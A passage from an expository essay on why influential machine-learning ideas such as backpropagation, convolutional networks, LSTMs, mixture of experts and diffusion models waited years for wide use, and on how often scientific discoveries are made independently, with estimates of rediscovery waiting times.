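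The paper's demonstrations were small but persuasive. One network learned two family trees of twelve people each from facts such as who was whose aunt. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, it answered the other four correctly. Some of its middle units came to represent a person's generation or branch of the family, although nobody had given it those categories. Terrence Sejnowski then used backpropagation to train NETtalk, a network with 18,629 weights, to read English aloud. NETtalk appeared on prime-time television.

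*Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes an interview in which Hinton recalls that machine learning researchers "really lost interest in backpropagation" after support vector machines, a method with a tidier mathematical theory, did better at recognising handwritten digits. Interest returned after 2012. In 2026, developers use backpropagation to train practically every neural network, including all the leading language models.

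### Convolutional networks and long short-term memory

A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. If it learns to detect an edge in one corner, it can detect the same edge anywhere, and it needs far fewer weights than a network that treats each position separately. Kunihiko Fukushima, inspired by studies of the visual cortex in cats, published the basic design in English in 1980. He did not train it with backpropagation, which researchers in his field had not yet noticed.

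LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs combined the two in 1989. They trained a network on 7,291 handwritten digits from American postal codes. Training took three days on a workstation, and the network misread about 5% of new digits. By the late 1990s, banks were using its successors to read cheques. But most researchers who worked with ordinary photographs used other methods until 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a convolutional network called AlexNet in the ImageNet contest. They had trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

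The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, argues that AlexNet's design and training method would have been "extremely recognizable" to LeCun in 1989. He gives most of the credit to the people who made chips faster and disks larger, and who built the image search engine and online labour market that ImageNet's creators used to collect and label the pictures. He slightly understates the role of new ideas. AlexNet's designers also used a simpler type of unit that made deep networks easier to train, and switched off units at random to stop the network from just memorising its examples. But those ideas seem very unlikely to have been enough with 1989's computers and a few thousand images.

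In 2026, convolutional networks are still common in cameras, medical imaging and factory inspection, where they run efficiently on small chips. Transformers have replaced them in most of the largest vision systems.

Long short-term memory (LSTM) addresses a problem with networks that read a sequence one item at a time. To learn that an early word affects a later one, backpropagation must carry the error back through every step between them, multiplying it by some factor each time. If the factor is 0.9, about 0.00003 of the error is left after 100 steps, which is too little to learn from. Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem in a German student thesis in 1991. In 1997 he and Schmidhuber published LSTM, which uses a memory cell that carries a value forward unchanged and learned switches called gates that control what enters and leaves the cell.

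Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber tested their long short-term memory (LSTM) network on artificial puzzles, some of which required it to remember something for more than 1,000 steps. Practical success needed further ideas. Felix Gers and colleagues soon added a gate that lets the network clear its stored memory. In 2006 Alex Graves and colleagues found a way to train a network on speech or handwriting without first marking where each sound or letter begins. LSTM networks won handwriting contests in 2009, and by 2016 Google was using them for voice search and translation.

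The transformer displaced LSTMs within a few years, largely because it processes all the words of a training text at once, while an LSTM must process them in order. In 2026, LSTMs are mostly used on small devices and for forecasting from series of measurements. Some recent large language models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, still use the idea behind LSTMs, combining a transformer's attention with layers that read in sequence and control their memory with similar gates.

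### Mixture of experts, diffusion models and learning curves

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Hinton introduced the mixture of experts in 1991. They divided a task among several small networks, called experts, and trained another network to decide how much to rely on each. They tested it on distinguishing spoken vowels. Every expert had to process every input, so their version saved no computation.

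In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google built a version of the mixture of experts that chose only a few experts for each word, sometimes out of thousands. They had to train the network not to send everything to the same few experts. Because the network used only a small fraction of its weights at a time, they could build it with up to 137 billion. Such savings would have been of little use in 1991, when networks were small enough to run in full. Google applied the method to large transformers in 2020 and 2021, and from late 2023 companies such as Mistral and DeepSeek released strong models that used it. In 2026 it is standard in the largest models whose designs are public.

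The length of the delay depends on what counts as the idea. Dividing work among experts dates from 1991, about 32 years before the method was widely used. But the method became popular because running only a few of the experts saves computation, and wide use came about six years after the 2017 paper on that technique.

Diffusion models took only a little longer. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced them in 2015, taking the idea from the physics of how particles spread out. They added noise to images in many small steps until only static remained, and trained a network to reverse each step. The network could then turn fresh static into a new image. The first results were unimpressive compared with those of generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Most researchers in the area were working on adversarial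 networks.

In 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel simplified training so that the network mainly had to predict the noise in an image. They also used a better network design, and their images rivalled the best of the time. Their model for small images trained in under eleven hours on a machine comparable to eight high-end graphics chips. A well-equipped laboratory could probably have trained the same model within a few weeks in 2016, so a lack of computing power explains little of the five-year delay. By 2022 popular image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion used diffusion models, and in 2026 these models and their close relatives remain the main method for generating images and video.

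The early work on learning curves had a more modest aim. In 1993 Corinna Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs wanted to avoid wasting computer time on poor designs, so they trained each one on small amounts of data and predicted its error on the full set. They used a curve of this form:

error = a + b / n^α

Here n is the number of training examples, a is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and b and α determine how far and how fast the error falls. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu found similar curves across translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI extended them to model size and training computation, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. OpenAI's GPT-3, which was far larger than its predecessor, followed within months.

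The mathematics had changed little since 1993. But nobody then could have paid for a network a million times larger, so the curve was useful for choosing between designs and gave no practical reason to build an enormous network. In 2026, AI companies use scaling laws, which developed from it, to plan their most expensive training runs.

### Dates and causes

| Idea | First statement | Convincing demonstration | Wide use | Years from statement to wide use | Main causes of the wait |
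|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970 | 1986 | late 1980s for neural networks, after 2012 for most of AI | about 17, or 42 | lack of attention, then too little computing and data |
| Convolutional networks | 1980 | 1989 | 2012 | 32 | no backpropagation, then too little computing and data |
| LSTM | 1997 | 2009 | about 2015 | 18 | missing companion ideas, too little computing and data |
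| Mixture of experts | 1991 | 2017 | about 2023 | 32 | networks too small to need it, no method for using only a few experts |
| Diffusion models | 2015 | 2020 | 2022 | 7 | attention on a rival method, no simple way to train them |
| Learning curves | 1993 | 2017 | 2020 | 27 | too little computing to exploit them, lack of attention |

Some of these dates are matters of judgement. A historian who counted only a practical product as a convincing demonstration would date the one for backpropagation several years later. The six delays are also not evidence of how long the average idea waits, because these ideas are well known partly for having waited. The transformer, by contrast, appeared in June 2017, and by the end of 2018 both OpenAI and Google had built influential language models on it.

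The causes often combine. Convolutional networks had to wait for backpropagation, which was already in print when Fukushima published his design. If he had known Linnainmaa's or Werbos's work, he might have built something like LeCun's network years earlier. One neglected thesis can therefore delay ideas that its author never thought of. A historian who looked only at convolutional networks would blame a missing companion idea, though the deeper cause was that researchers had overlooked published work.

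A delay blamed on a lack of data can also be due to a lack of interest. ImageNet relied on a supply of online photographs that barely existed in 1995 and grew steadily afterwards, but it also depended on a few people deciding that labelling millions of pictures was worth the trouble.

Work on a related subject can unexpectedly draw attention to a neglected paper. Van Raan describes a 1994 paper on flat sheets of silicon atoms that drew little attention for almost fifteen years, until researchers working on graphene, the carbon equivalent, took an interest in it. A reader in 2000 could not have predicted from the silicon paper alone when that would happen.

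### The hardware lottery

Computing power helps some ideas more than others. In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker describes how a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. A good idea that suits existing tools badly can look like a failure, and researchers may abandon it for decades.

Neural networks lost this lottery for a long time because an ordinary processor carries out only a few calculations at a time, while a neural network needs millions of similar multiplications that could all happen together. They won it with graphics chips, which engineers designed to colour the many pixels of a video game at once and which happen to suit these calculations. The blog Computer Architecture Today contrasts two training runs from 2012, Google's on tens of thousands of processor cores and AlexNet's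 on two graphics chips. The early designers of graphics chips were trying to sell games, so a forecaster following neural network research would have had little reason to watch them.

Graphics chips then influenced which neural networks did well. Transformers make better use of these chips than LSTMs, which read text in order and so leave most of the chip idle. Companies have since designed chips for the large matrix multiplications that transformers use. Hooker warns that specialised hardware makes it "increasingly costly to stray off of the beaten path", because a researcher with an unusual idea must compete against methods that have billions of dollars' worth of suitable machines.

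*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that the field might neglect text diffusion for this reason. A text diffusion model refines a whole passage over several rounds, whereas an ordinary language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. Text diffusion is not a very good example, because it also relies on large matrix multiplications, and both Google and the start-up Inception Labs demonstrated fast versions on existing hardware in 2025. The warning applies better to methods that need many small steps in strict order, or that activate scattered parts of a network unpredictably. Poor results from such a method on today's chips are weak evidence against it, and cheaper chips of the same kind may not help it much.

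### Which waits a forecaster can predict

A wait for cheaper computing can be estimated with a short formula. If an idea needs R times as much computation as people can now afford, and the affordable amount grows by a factor g each year, then

wait in years = ln R / ln g

Suppose a method needs 1,000 times as much computation as current budgets can buy. If budgets stay fixed and computation per dollar grows by its long-run factor of 1.5 a year, the wait is about 17 years. If spending also rises, so that total computation grows fourfold a year, as it recently has for the largest training runs, the wait is 5 years. Underestimating R by a factor of ten makes the forecast only about six years too early at the slower rate and less than two at the faster one.

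Convolutional networks allow a rough check of the formula. Judging by the sizes of the networks and the number of examples each processed in training, AlexNet took about seven million times as much arithmetic as LeCun's digit network of 1989. If the amount of computing a dollar buys grows 1.5-fold a year and the budget stays fixed, the formula gives a wait of 39 years, until 2028. AlexNet arrived sixteen years before that, on two graphics cards that cost much less than a 1989 workstation. The general price trend for computing overestimated the wait because convolutional networks happened to suit graphics chips. Nobody in 1989 knew that seven million was the right multiple, which a forecaster would also have needed. "Partly predictable" here means knowing that the wait would be decades rather than years or centuries.

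When inattention caused the wait, there is no R to estimate. Nobody could have measured how close Kanal was to reading the dissertation on his desk, or how many more months Hinton would spend on Boltzmann machines.

Backpropagation is a good test of this distinction, because people who were there disagree about why it took so long to come into use. Marvin Minsky, the most influential critic of early neural networks, said in an interview quoted by Liu that the method typically takes 100,000 repetitions, and that computers in 1970 were perhaps "too slow and expensive to do it". He also doubted that it could learn anything difficult.

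Werbos blamed the delay in using backpropagation on a belief that brain cells are either fully on or fully off. Researchers had modelled the units of their networks on these cells. Backpropagation cannot train on-off units, because it relies on how much a small change in a unit's input affects its output, and in an on-off unit the effect is nearly always zero. Werbos proposed smooth units and took measurements from a neurophysiology textbook to Minsky to show that they were realistic. Werbos remembers Minsky replying that everybody knew a neuron was "a 1-0 spike generator" and that nobody would believe two outsiders who said otherwise.

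Bernard Widrow, who spent years in the 1960s trying to train two-layer networks, supports Werbos's account. He said his group "would have given our eye teeth" for something like backpropagation, but all their units had sharp thresholds and nobody knew they should be smooth. Because control engineers were already using nearly the same mathematics, Liu finds this so puzzling that he puts bad luck first in his list of explanations.

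The demonstrations of 1986 help to settle the matter, because their running time on an older machine can be estimated. In one, a network with six inputs and two middle units learned to recognise symmetrical patterns. It went through all 64 possible patterns 1,425 times, which makes 91,200 repetitions, close to Minsky's figure. At roughly 150 arithmetic operations each, that comes to about 14 million operations. The IBM 7094, a 1960s machine that Linnainmaa's university used in Copenhagen for heavy jobs, could do something like 100,000 a second, so it would have needed two or three minutes. The family-tree network, with 576 connections and 150,000 repetitions, would have taken an hour or two.

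These estimates cover only the final runs, and researchers usually need many failed attempts first. Computer time was so scarce that Werbos took courses partly to get it. Even so, a determined laboratory could have produced the 1986 results in 1970. Minsky was right about the number of repetitions, but computers of the time could run that many for a problem of this size. Backpropagation fits Zuckerman and Lederberg's definition of a postmature discovery, at least for neural network researchers in the 1960s. The mathematics was available, anyone who knew calculus could have followed the method, and Widrow would have seen its value immediately.

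Limited computing power explains the later part of the delay much better than the earlier part. On the same IBM machine, training the 1989 digit network would have taken about a week, provided the digit images had been collected, while training AlexNet would have taken roughly 150,000 years. Minsky's doubts about difficult problems were therefore reasonable for any computer he was likely to use, and no amount of enthusiasm in 1970 could have produced the 2012 results much sooner.

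Rumelhart's behaviour suggests how much the earlier part depended on chance. In 1983, a year after he had found backpropagation, he went to a meeting in Pittsburgh with slides for two talks. One was on backpropagation, but at the last minute he decided to give the other.

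## How often several people make the same discovery

If Rumelhart had never gone back to backpropagation, other neural network researchers would probably still have learned of it within a few years, because Parker and LeCun had each worked out a version by 1985. Sociologists call a discovery a multiple if two or more people or teams make it independently, and a singleton if only one does. If most important ideas are multiples, a field seldom depends on any one person's choices, but if most are singletons, a lost dissertation can delay the field by decades.

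### Lists of multiples

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 multiples to support the view that inventions become inevitable once a society has the knowledge they require. The list includes sunspots, which four astronomers observed with early telescopes in about 1611, and the steamboat, which five people claimed to have invented. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton analysed 264 multiples. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 31 had between four and six, one had seven, and two had nine.

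Several people independently proposed the theory of multiples, the idea that different people often make the same discovery independently. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) lists about twenty people who had put it forward since the early nineteenth century, including Friedrich Engels, Albert Einstein and editorial writers for the London *Times*.

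Only about a fifth of Merton's 264 multiples fell within a single year, and about a third spanned ten years or more, even though people often call multiples "simultaneous" discoveries. His count included cases in which a scientist unknowingly repeated a discovery made years before. Charles Darwin had held his theory of natural selection for about twenty years when Alfred Russel Wallace's version reached him in 1858. *Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999) gives a more recent example. Groups at IBM and the Japanese company NEC usually get the credit for discovering single-wall carbon nanotubes in the 1990s, but there is evidence that Russian researchers had reported them in the 1950s.

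Forecasters can't assume that a discovery made by several people would have arrived that year anyway, because in a third of Merton's cases the last discoverer came at least a decade after the first. On the other hand, some people who were close to a discovery must have stopped work when they heard about it, and the list leaves them out.

It is also hard to tell whether two discoverers worked independently. In Vienna in 1884, Sigmund Freud suggested to a friend, the eye doctor Leopold Königstein, that cocaine might anaesthetise the eye. Another friend, Carl Koller, did the decisive experiment, and Königstein then claimed to be a co-discoverer. Freud had talked to both men about the drug, yet a historian could still record this as a doublet.

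The surviving evidence on whether discoveries were independent often comes from people with a stake in the answer. When Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz accused each other of stealing the calculus, the Royal Society appointed a committee to investigate. Newton, the Society's president, chose committee members who favoured him, directed their work and drafted one of their reports. Historians now agree that the two men worked independently.

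### Why a list gives no rate

Working out how common multiples are requires a count of all discoveries, and none of these researchers counted the singletons. Merton's 264 multiples could be half of 528 discoveries or 1% of 26,400. A longer list of multiples would not help, because it would still leave out the singletons.

In a 1961 passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that look like singletons. On this view, a singleton is usually a discovery whose other discoverers gave up when they read the first paper, or never published. That must be true of some singletons, but the proposal is very hard to test because one can always suppose that an unknown rival existed. Merton was more cautious about the conditions that make a discovery inevitable. He pointed out in 1963 that historians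 know who solved a problem, but usually do not know how many others tried and failed.

In *Abstracts 1-199*, which summarises his own papers on the psychology of creativity, Simonton concludes that the lists may also greatly understate the number of multiples, especially those with few discoverers. A likely reason is that a historian who overlooks just one discoverer in a multiple of two will record it as a single discovery. Simonton later analysed a larger set of 579 multiples and found that a model based mainly on chance fitted them better than theories based on genius or the spirit of the age.

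To get a usable rate of multiple discovery, a researcher has to choose a set of projects, papers or patents without knowing which are multiples, and then count how many are.

### Surveys of scientists

The simplest way to measure how often several people make the same discovery is to ask scientists whether they have been scooped, meaning that someone working independently published their result first. In the spring of 1966, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. According to Clancy's research review, *How common is independent discovery?*, 63% said they had been scooped at least once, and 16% said it had happened more than once.

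Those figures cover whole careers. Hagstrom also asked how worried the scientists were that someone would scoop their current research, and 1.2% answered that someone already had. Clancy assumes that the respondents were on average halfway through their projects and that the risk of being scooped is the same at every stage, which makes the risk over a whole project about 2.5%.

This figure is the share of projects that lose a race. Each loser has a winner, so about 5% of projects would be in a race. Rates of multiple discovery can differ by a factor of two just because one researcher counts discoveries and another counts the teams that made them.

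The two halves of the survey do not fit together well. At a risk of 2.5% per project, a scientist would need about 39 projects to have a 63% chance of losing at least one race. Senior chemists may have completed that many by 1966, but most of the younger respondents, and most mathematicians, surely had not. One explanation is that scientists who lose a race often drop the project, which then no longer counts as current research. Another is that people remember looser overlaps as scoops when they look back over a career. The survey let each respondent decide whether the rival's result was the same. So 2.5% is a reasonable estimate, but the true rate in 1966 could have been two or three times as high.

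### Protein structures

Structural biology offers a better record, because journals usually require researchers to deposit their results in one archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. Researchers pass X-rays through a crystal of a protein and build a three-dimensional model that fits the pattern of scattered rays. The archive normally keeps this model confidential until it is published. If a second team submits a model of the same protein during that time, neither team can have copied the other's from the archive.

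The economists Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used these records to identify races and follow the teams that lost. Clancy, using a 2020 version of their work, reports that more than one team independently solved 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017. This is close to the estimate from Hagstrom's survey, although the field, period and method differ.

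The archive solves several problems with lists. It includes nearly all protein models, so researchers can count the singletons. It also preserves results that never appeared in a journal. Hill and Stein found that scooped teams were less likely to publish in top journals and received 21% fewer citations, so a historian working from famous papers would miss many of these teams.

The archive still understates the number of teams working on the same protein, because a team appears in it only after finishing a model. A team that is still growing its crystals when a rival publishes may give up and never appear. Hill and Stein may also overcount races, because they group closely related proteins together, and some of the competing teams may have had slightly different targets.

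Proteins also differ from most new ideas in that biologists usually know a protein exists, and that somebody should work out its structure, long before anyone does. The 2.9% rate describes how often two teams answer the same known question at about the same time. It is weaker evidence about discoveries like bacterial sex, where the hard part was asking the question.

### New words in a field

Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, tried to count new ideas more directly. Evolutionary medicine applies the theory of evolution to health and disease, and it advances largely by borrowing concepts from other fields. The researchers collected 6,456 papers by people interested in the subject. Their software picked out technical words by comparing how often each word appeared in a paper and in ordinary American English. They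 counted a word as new if it had not appeared in the collection's earlier papers, going back to 1991.

According to Clancy, 3,488 new words entered the collection from 2007 to 2011 and appeared again in at least one later year. For 197 of them (5.6%), more than one paper introduced the word in the same year. Clancy thinks 2–3% is more plausible, because the 197 include cases where the same author wrote both papers.

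A stricter count by Painter and colleagues gives little support for such a large correction. They kept only words that more than one paper had introduced and that then appeared in every later year. Five words qualified: metabolites, chromatin, triglyceride, epigenome and exome. Together, 22 papers introduced them. Four of the six papers that introduced "epigenome" shared authors, so the researchers treated them as one event. That left 19 independent introductions, with at least three for each word. Five words are too few to settle the matter.

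The more serious problem is that two papers can introduce the same word without making the same discovery. "Triglyceride", the main component of fats and oils, first appeared in the collection in 2009, in five papers. Three were about fat and liver health, one was about how rats' lungs mature, and one was about a group of conditions linked to heart disease and diabetes in Samoans. Doctors had been measuring triglycerides for decades. Painter and colleagues acknowledge this and define the innovation as the field's adoption of the concept rather than the concept itself. Even so, a rat study and a survey of Samoans are not a multiple in Merton's sense, and 5.6% is probably too high an estimate of the rate of independent discovery.

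Counting words can also miss real multiples, because a second discoverer may use a different name. *What's in a name?* describes how biochemists rediscovered a forgotten idea called "fluctuation fit" and named it "conformational selection". Both terms refer to proteins that keep changing shape until another molecule binds to a shape that suits it.

### Patent interferences

Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else had applied first. When two applications claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office could open a proceeding called an interference to decide who had invented it first. Clancy uses data from Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds on all 1,329 interference decisions between 1998 and 2014. He compares these with the 6.3 million successful applications from 1996 to 2012, allowing two years for a decision. That is about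 one interference for every 4,700 patents, or 0.02%.

Not all of the 1,329 cases were real multiples. In 3.5% of them, the office ruled that the inventions did not conflict, and in others one side settled or withdrew before anyone could tell. But these cases are too few to explain why the rate is more than a hundred times lower than for proteins.

The legal test explains the low rate better. An interference requires two parties to claim the same invention in overlapping terms and to keep contesting it. Lawyers can often narrow a claim to avoid a conflict, and an inventor who learns that a rival has an earlier date may abandon the application. Inventors also search existing patents before they spend money on an idea. So 0.02% is best read as the rate of legal contests over identical claims, and it is a very poor measure of how often two engineers think of the same thing.

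Clancy's second estimate from the same patent system is very different. Patent examiners record which earlier patents they use to reject an application. Clancy counts the patents they used to reject applications that inventors later abandoned, and estimates that inventors might reinvent up to 8% of patented inventions over the following decade. He is unsure about the figure, which would be too high if many of those applicants knew about the earlier patent and failed to make their version different enough, and too low if many potential reinventors found the patent and never applied.

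Some applicants probably did not know about the earlier invention. In 2000 the patent office began publishing most applications after 18 months, instead of keeping them secret until it granted a patent. Lück and colleagues, whose study Clancy describes, found that this change reduced the number of later applications that conflicted with pending ones by 5–15%. Most conflicts still occurred even when inventors could have looked up the rival application, perhaps because patents are hard to search.

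### Twin papers

Another way to find multiples is to look at which papers other scientists cite together. When researchers cannot credit a discovery to one paper, they often cite two side by side in the same brackets. Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, wrote a program to find pairs of papers that are frequently cited this way, and it found 10,927 in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. According to Clancy, the paired papers tend to use similar language and appear close together in time, often back to back in the same issue of a journal.

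Marx and Hsu (2020), in *Revisiting the Entrepreneurial Commercialization of Academic Science*, extended the method to all fields. They wanted to know why some scientists start companies to sell their discoveries and others do not, and twins let them compare teams that had found the same thing. They began with more than 42 million articles from 1955 to 2017 and looked for pairs that met five conditions:

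- the papers came out no more than a year apart;
- they had no authors in common;
- each had at least five citations;
- they shared half of their citations;
- at least one later paper cited both.

This left 40,392 candidate papers. Marx and Hsu then checked whether later authors cited the two papers next to each other. This required the full text of the citing papers, but there were more than 1.2 million of them, many behind paywalls. Over 19 months they obtained about 280,000 free copies, enough to check 29,257 of the candidates. Of those, 23,851 passed, representing 11,923 discoveries.

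The pairs seem reliable. When Bikard and Matt Marx developed this version of the method, ten postdoctoral researchers they hired read dozens of the pairs and found no false matches. For Marx and Hsu's purpose, it did not matter how many other twins they had missed.

The limits on which papers could qualify matter a great deal when estimating a rate. The 23,851 papers are less than 0.06% of the articles in the starting set, but most of those articles could never have qualified, however many people had made the same discovery. Many papers never receive five citations, and others have enough citations but none from a paper whose full text is free. Bikard's count has the same weakness. His pairs amount to fewer than 4 for every 10,000 papers in PubMed, and nobody knows even roughly what share of those papers was eligible. If it was one in ten, the rate among eligible papers would be nearly 4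 in 1,000, and if it was one in a hundred, the rate would be nearly 4 in 100.

The one-year limit would exclude even more, by itself ruling out about four fifths of Merton's multiples and the versions of backpropagation by Linnainmaa, Werbos and Rumelhart. The method also requires the scientific community to have noticed both papers and given them similar credit. It therefore finds discoveries made at nearly the same time, and misses cases in which the second came more than a year later or the first was forgotten.

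### What counts as the same discovery

| Evidence | What counts as the same | Share of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interferences, from Clancy | conflicting legal claims that both sides pursue | successful patent applications | 0.02% |
| Hagstrom's survey, from Clancy | whatever the scooped scientist considers the same | research projects | about 2.5% |
| Hill and Stein, from Clancy | finished models of closely related proteins | proteins | 2.9% |
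| Painter and colleagues, from Clancy | a technical word new to the field in the same year | new words that appear again | 5.6% |
| Rejected applications, from Clancy | an earlier patent that blocks a later application | patents, over ten years | up to 8% |

The highest rate in the table is about 400 times the lowest, and both come from the same patent office. Part of the gap arises because the higher figure allows ten years for a second inventor to appear. Most of the rest is probably due to differences in how similar two inventions must be to count as the same.

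The number of people who made a discovery depends on how narrowly it is described, and any discovery is unique if described in enough detail. Backpropagation is an example. If the discovery is an efficient way to work backwards through a calculation, at least half a dozen people made it over a quarter of a century. If it is the use of that method to train neural networks, the discoverers were Werbos, Rumelhart, Parker, LeCun and perhaps a few others. If it is the demonstration that a trained network forms useful categories of its own, the 1986 paper may have been the only one.

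Discoveries are also hard to count because people sometimes see a phenomenon without realizing that it needs explaining. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 while experimenting with a glass tube that produces a beam of electrons. Ione explains that many physicists were using such tubes, and that two men in Philadelphia had accidentally made an X-ray picture several years earlier and filed it away. William Crookes, who invented the tube, noticed that photographic plates fogged when he left them near it, and complained to the manufacturer about defective equipment. Similarly, others had seen mould kill bacteria about fifty years before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin. Both discoveries are multiples if these earlier sightings count, but singletons if a discoverer must have understood that there was something to explain.

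For forecasting, a second discovery matters if it could have replaced the first. Parker's and LeCun's work meets this test because either could have given the field a usable training method, but Crookes's fogged plates do not, because physicists learned nothing from them. The survey and the protein records are the best guides in the table by this test, and both suggest that for two or three discoveries in a hundred, someone else makes the same discovery soon afterwards. As measures of similarity, the interferences are much too strict for forecasting and the keywords are much too loose.

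### Promising targets

The 2–3% average includes much routine work that few people would have thought of repeating. Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know in advance will be important, and uncommon for other ideas.

The best evidence for this again comes from proteins. Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* begins with a model of how scientists choose which problems to work on and how long to spend on them. More time produces better work, but it also gives a rival more time to publish first. The model predicts that the problems with the greatest potential will get the most rushed solutions, because they attract the most scientists, who then face the greatest risk of losing the race.

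Hill and Stein tested this with the Protein Data Bank. They estimated each protein's potential from what biologists knew about it beforehand and compared that with the number of competing teams. The results in Stein's doctoral thesis (2021) match the prediction. Proteins with greater potential had more competition, and teams finished them faster and produced models of lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that fear of rivals was a large part of the cause. Kellogg Insight (2025), a business school magazine, reports that teams finished the most competitive proteins two months sooner. It also reports that scientists expected a scooped project to lose 59% of its citations, nearly three times the actual loss.

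The average rate can be low even when the rate for the best targets is much higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of proteins have a 2% chance of attracting a second successful team and the most promising 5% have a 20% chance. The average is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%, the same as the rate in the real data. A forecaster who applied 2.9% to one of the promising proteins would underestimate its chance by a factor of about seven. The real gap between the promising proteins and the rest could be larger than the archive shows, because faster winners leave their rivals less time to finish, and the archive omits rivals who do not finish.

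Merton's list fits this picture, since he drew his cases from the work of historians, who write about important discoveries. The keyword study does not show that important ideas are more likely to be multiples. Papers that introduced the five lasting words received more citations than the average paper in evolutionary medicine, but Painter and colleagues did not compare them with papers that were alone in introducing a lasting word.

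Scientists compete in this way only when they can see a target's value before anyone reaches it. Continual learning in AI is such a target, because researchers at every large company know they want it and can describe what success would look like. Sex in bacteria was not one in 1940, because most biologists thought it was impossible.

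## What duplicate discoveries imply about waiting times

If Lederberg had never joined Tatum's laboratory, someone else would presumably have discovered sex in bacteria eventually. The time this would have taken is the rediscovery wait. Nobody can observe it, because Lederberg and Tatum did make the discovery. But if many people are close to finding an idea, duplicates should be common and the rediscovery wait short, so researchers can estimate the wait from how common duplicates are.

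### From a share of duplicates to a number of years

The calculation uses the discovery rate, λ, which here means the chance per year that someone other than the actual discoverer finds the idea. Suppose this rate never changes, and divide a window of w years into n short, equal periods. The chance that nobody finds the idea in one of those periods is 1 − λw/n, and the chance that nobody finds it in any of them is (1 − λw/n)ⁿ. As the periods get shorter, this approaches exp(−λw), so

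chance of a duplicate within w years = 1 − exp(−λw)

If a share d of discoveries have a duplicate within w years, rearranging gives the rate:

λ = −ln(1 − d) / w

The mean wait for rediscovery is 1/λ, just as a die with a one-in-six chance of showing a six takes six throws on average to show one. The same rate can give both the frequency of duplicates and the mean wait because the people who produce duplicates are the people who would have made the discovery if the original discoverer had not.

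Clancy applies this reasoning to the rates from the survey of scientists and the protein records. He assumes that research takes a year from idea to publication, and that rivals scoop 2–3% of projects in that time. If the original researcher drops the idea, the chance that nobody else has published it 20 years later is between 0.97²⁰ and 0.98²⁰, or 54–67%. The mean wait is 33 to 50 years. If research takes two years instead, the 2–3% risk is spread over twice the time, so the chance of a 20-year gap rises to 74–82% and the mean wait doubles.

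| Chance of discovery in a year | Basis | Mean wait | Nobody finds it in 5 years | Nobody finds it in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Clancy's lowest case | 1,000 years | 99.5% | 98% |
| 0.8% | Clancy's upper estimate for patents | about 120 years | 96% | 85% |
| 2% | low end for research projects | about 50 years | 90% | 67% |
| 3% | high end for research projects | 33 years | 86% | 54% |
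| 10% | Clancy's illustration for important ideas | 9.5 years | 59% | 12% |

Most waits are shorter than the mean. At a discovery rate of 2% a year, half of all waits end within 34 years, and a few very long ones pull the mean up to 50. A constant rate also means that an idea gets no closer to discovery as time passes. If nobody has found it after 30 years, the mean remaining wait is still 50 years.

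The length of the window matters as much as the share of duplicates. Clancy's window is the length of a research project, but the protein archive's window is only the time before the first team's model becomes public. If that time is usually six months, a 2.9% share of duplicates implies a rate of about 5.9% a year. The mean wait is then 17 years, and the chance of a gap of at least 20 years is 31%. Clancy's figures could be wrong by a factor of two even if the count of duplicates is exact.

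### Estimating how many discoveries nobody makes

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed a related model that has no dates in it. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men reaching into a tree with 1,000 apples. Several men grasp the same apple, while other apples stay untouched. The apples stand for feasible discoveries and the men for successful attempts. If each attempt is equally likely to land on any discovery, the number of people who make a given discovery follows the Poisson distribution, the usual formula for counts of independent random events:

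P(k) = μᵏ e^(−μ) / k!

Here P(k) is the share of feasible discoveries that exactly k people make, and μ is the average number of people who make each one. In Price's orchard μ is 1, so people miss 37% of the discoveries, make 37% once, and make 26% more than once.

Merton's list lets us estimate μ without counting singletons. Dividing the formula for three discoverers by the formula for two gives μ/3. Merton listed 51 triplets and 179 doublets, a ratio of 0.285, so μ is about 0.85. At that value, people miss 43% of feasible discoveries, make 36% once and make 21% more than once.

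In 1978, Simonton fitted the Poisson distribution to Merton's list and to Ogburn and Thomas's, and found that it accounted for almost all the variation in the number of discoverers. He concluded that a large proportion of possible discoveries fail completely, and that progress in science and technology is therefore "to a large measure indeterminate."

If historians tend to overlook a second discoverer, as Simonton suspected, the true share of missed discoveries is even higher. For example, if Merton's sources recorded every triplet but only half of the doublets, adding the missing doublets halves the ratio of triplets to doublets, which lowers μ to 0.43 and raises the share of feasible discoveries that people miss to 65%.

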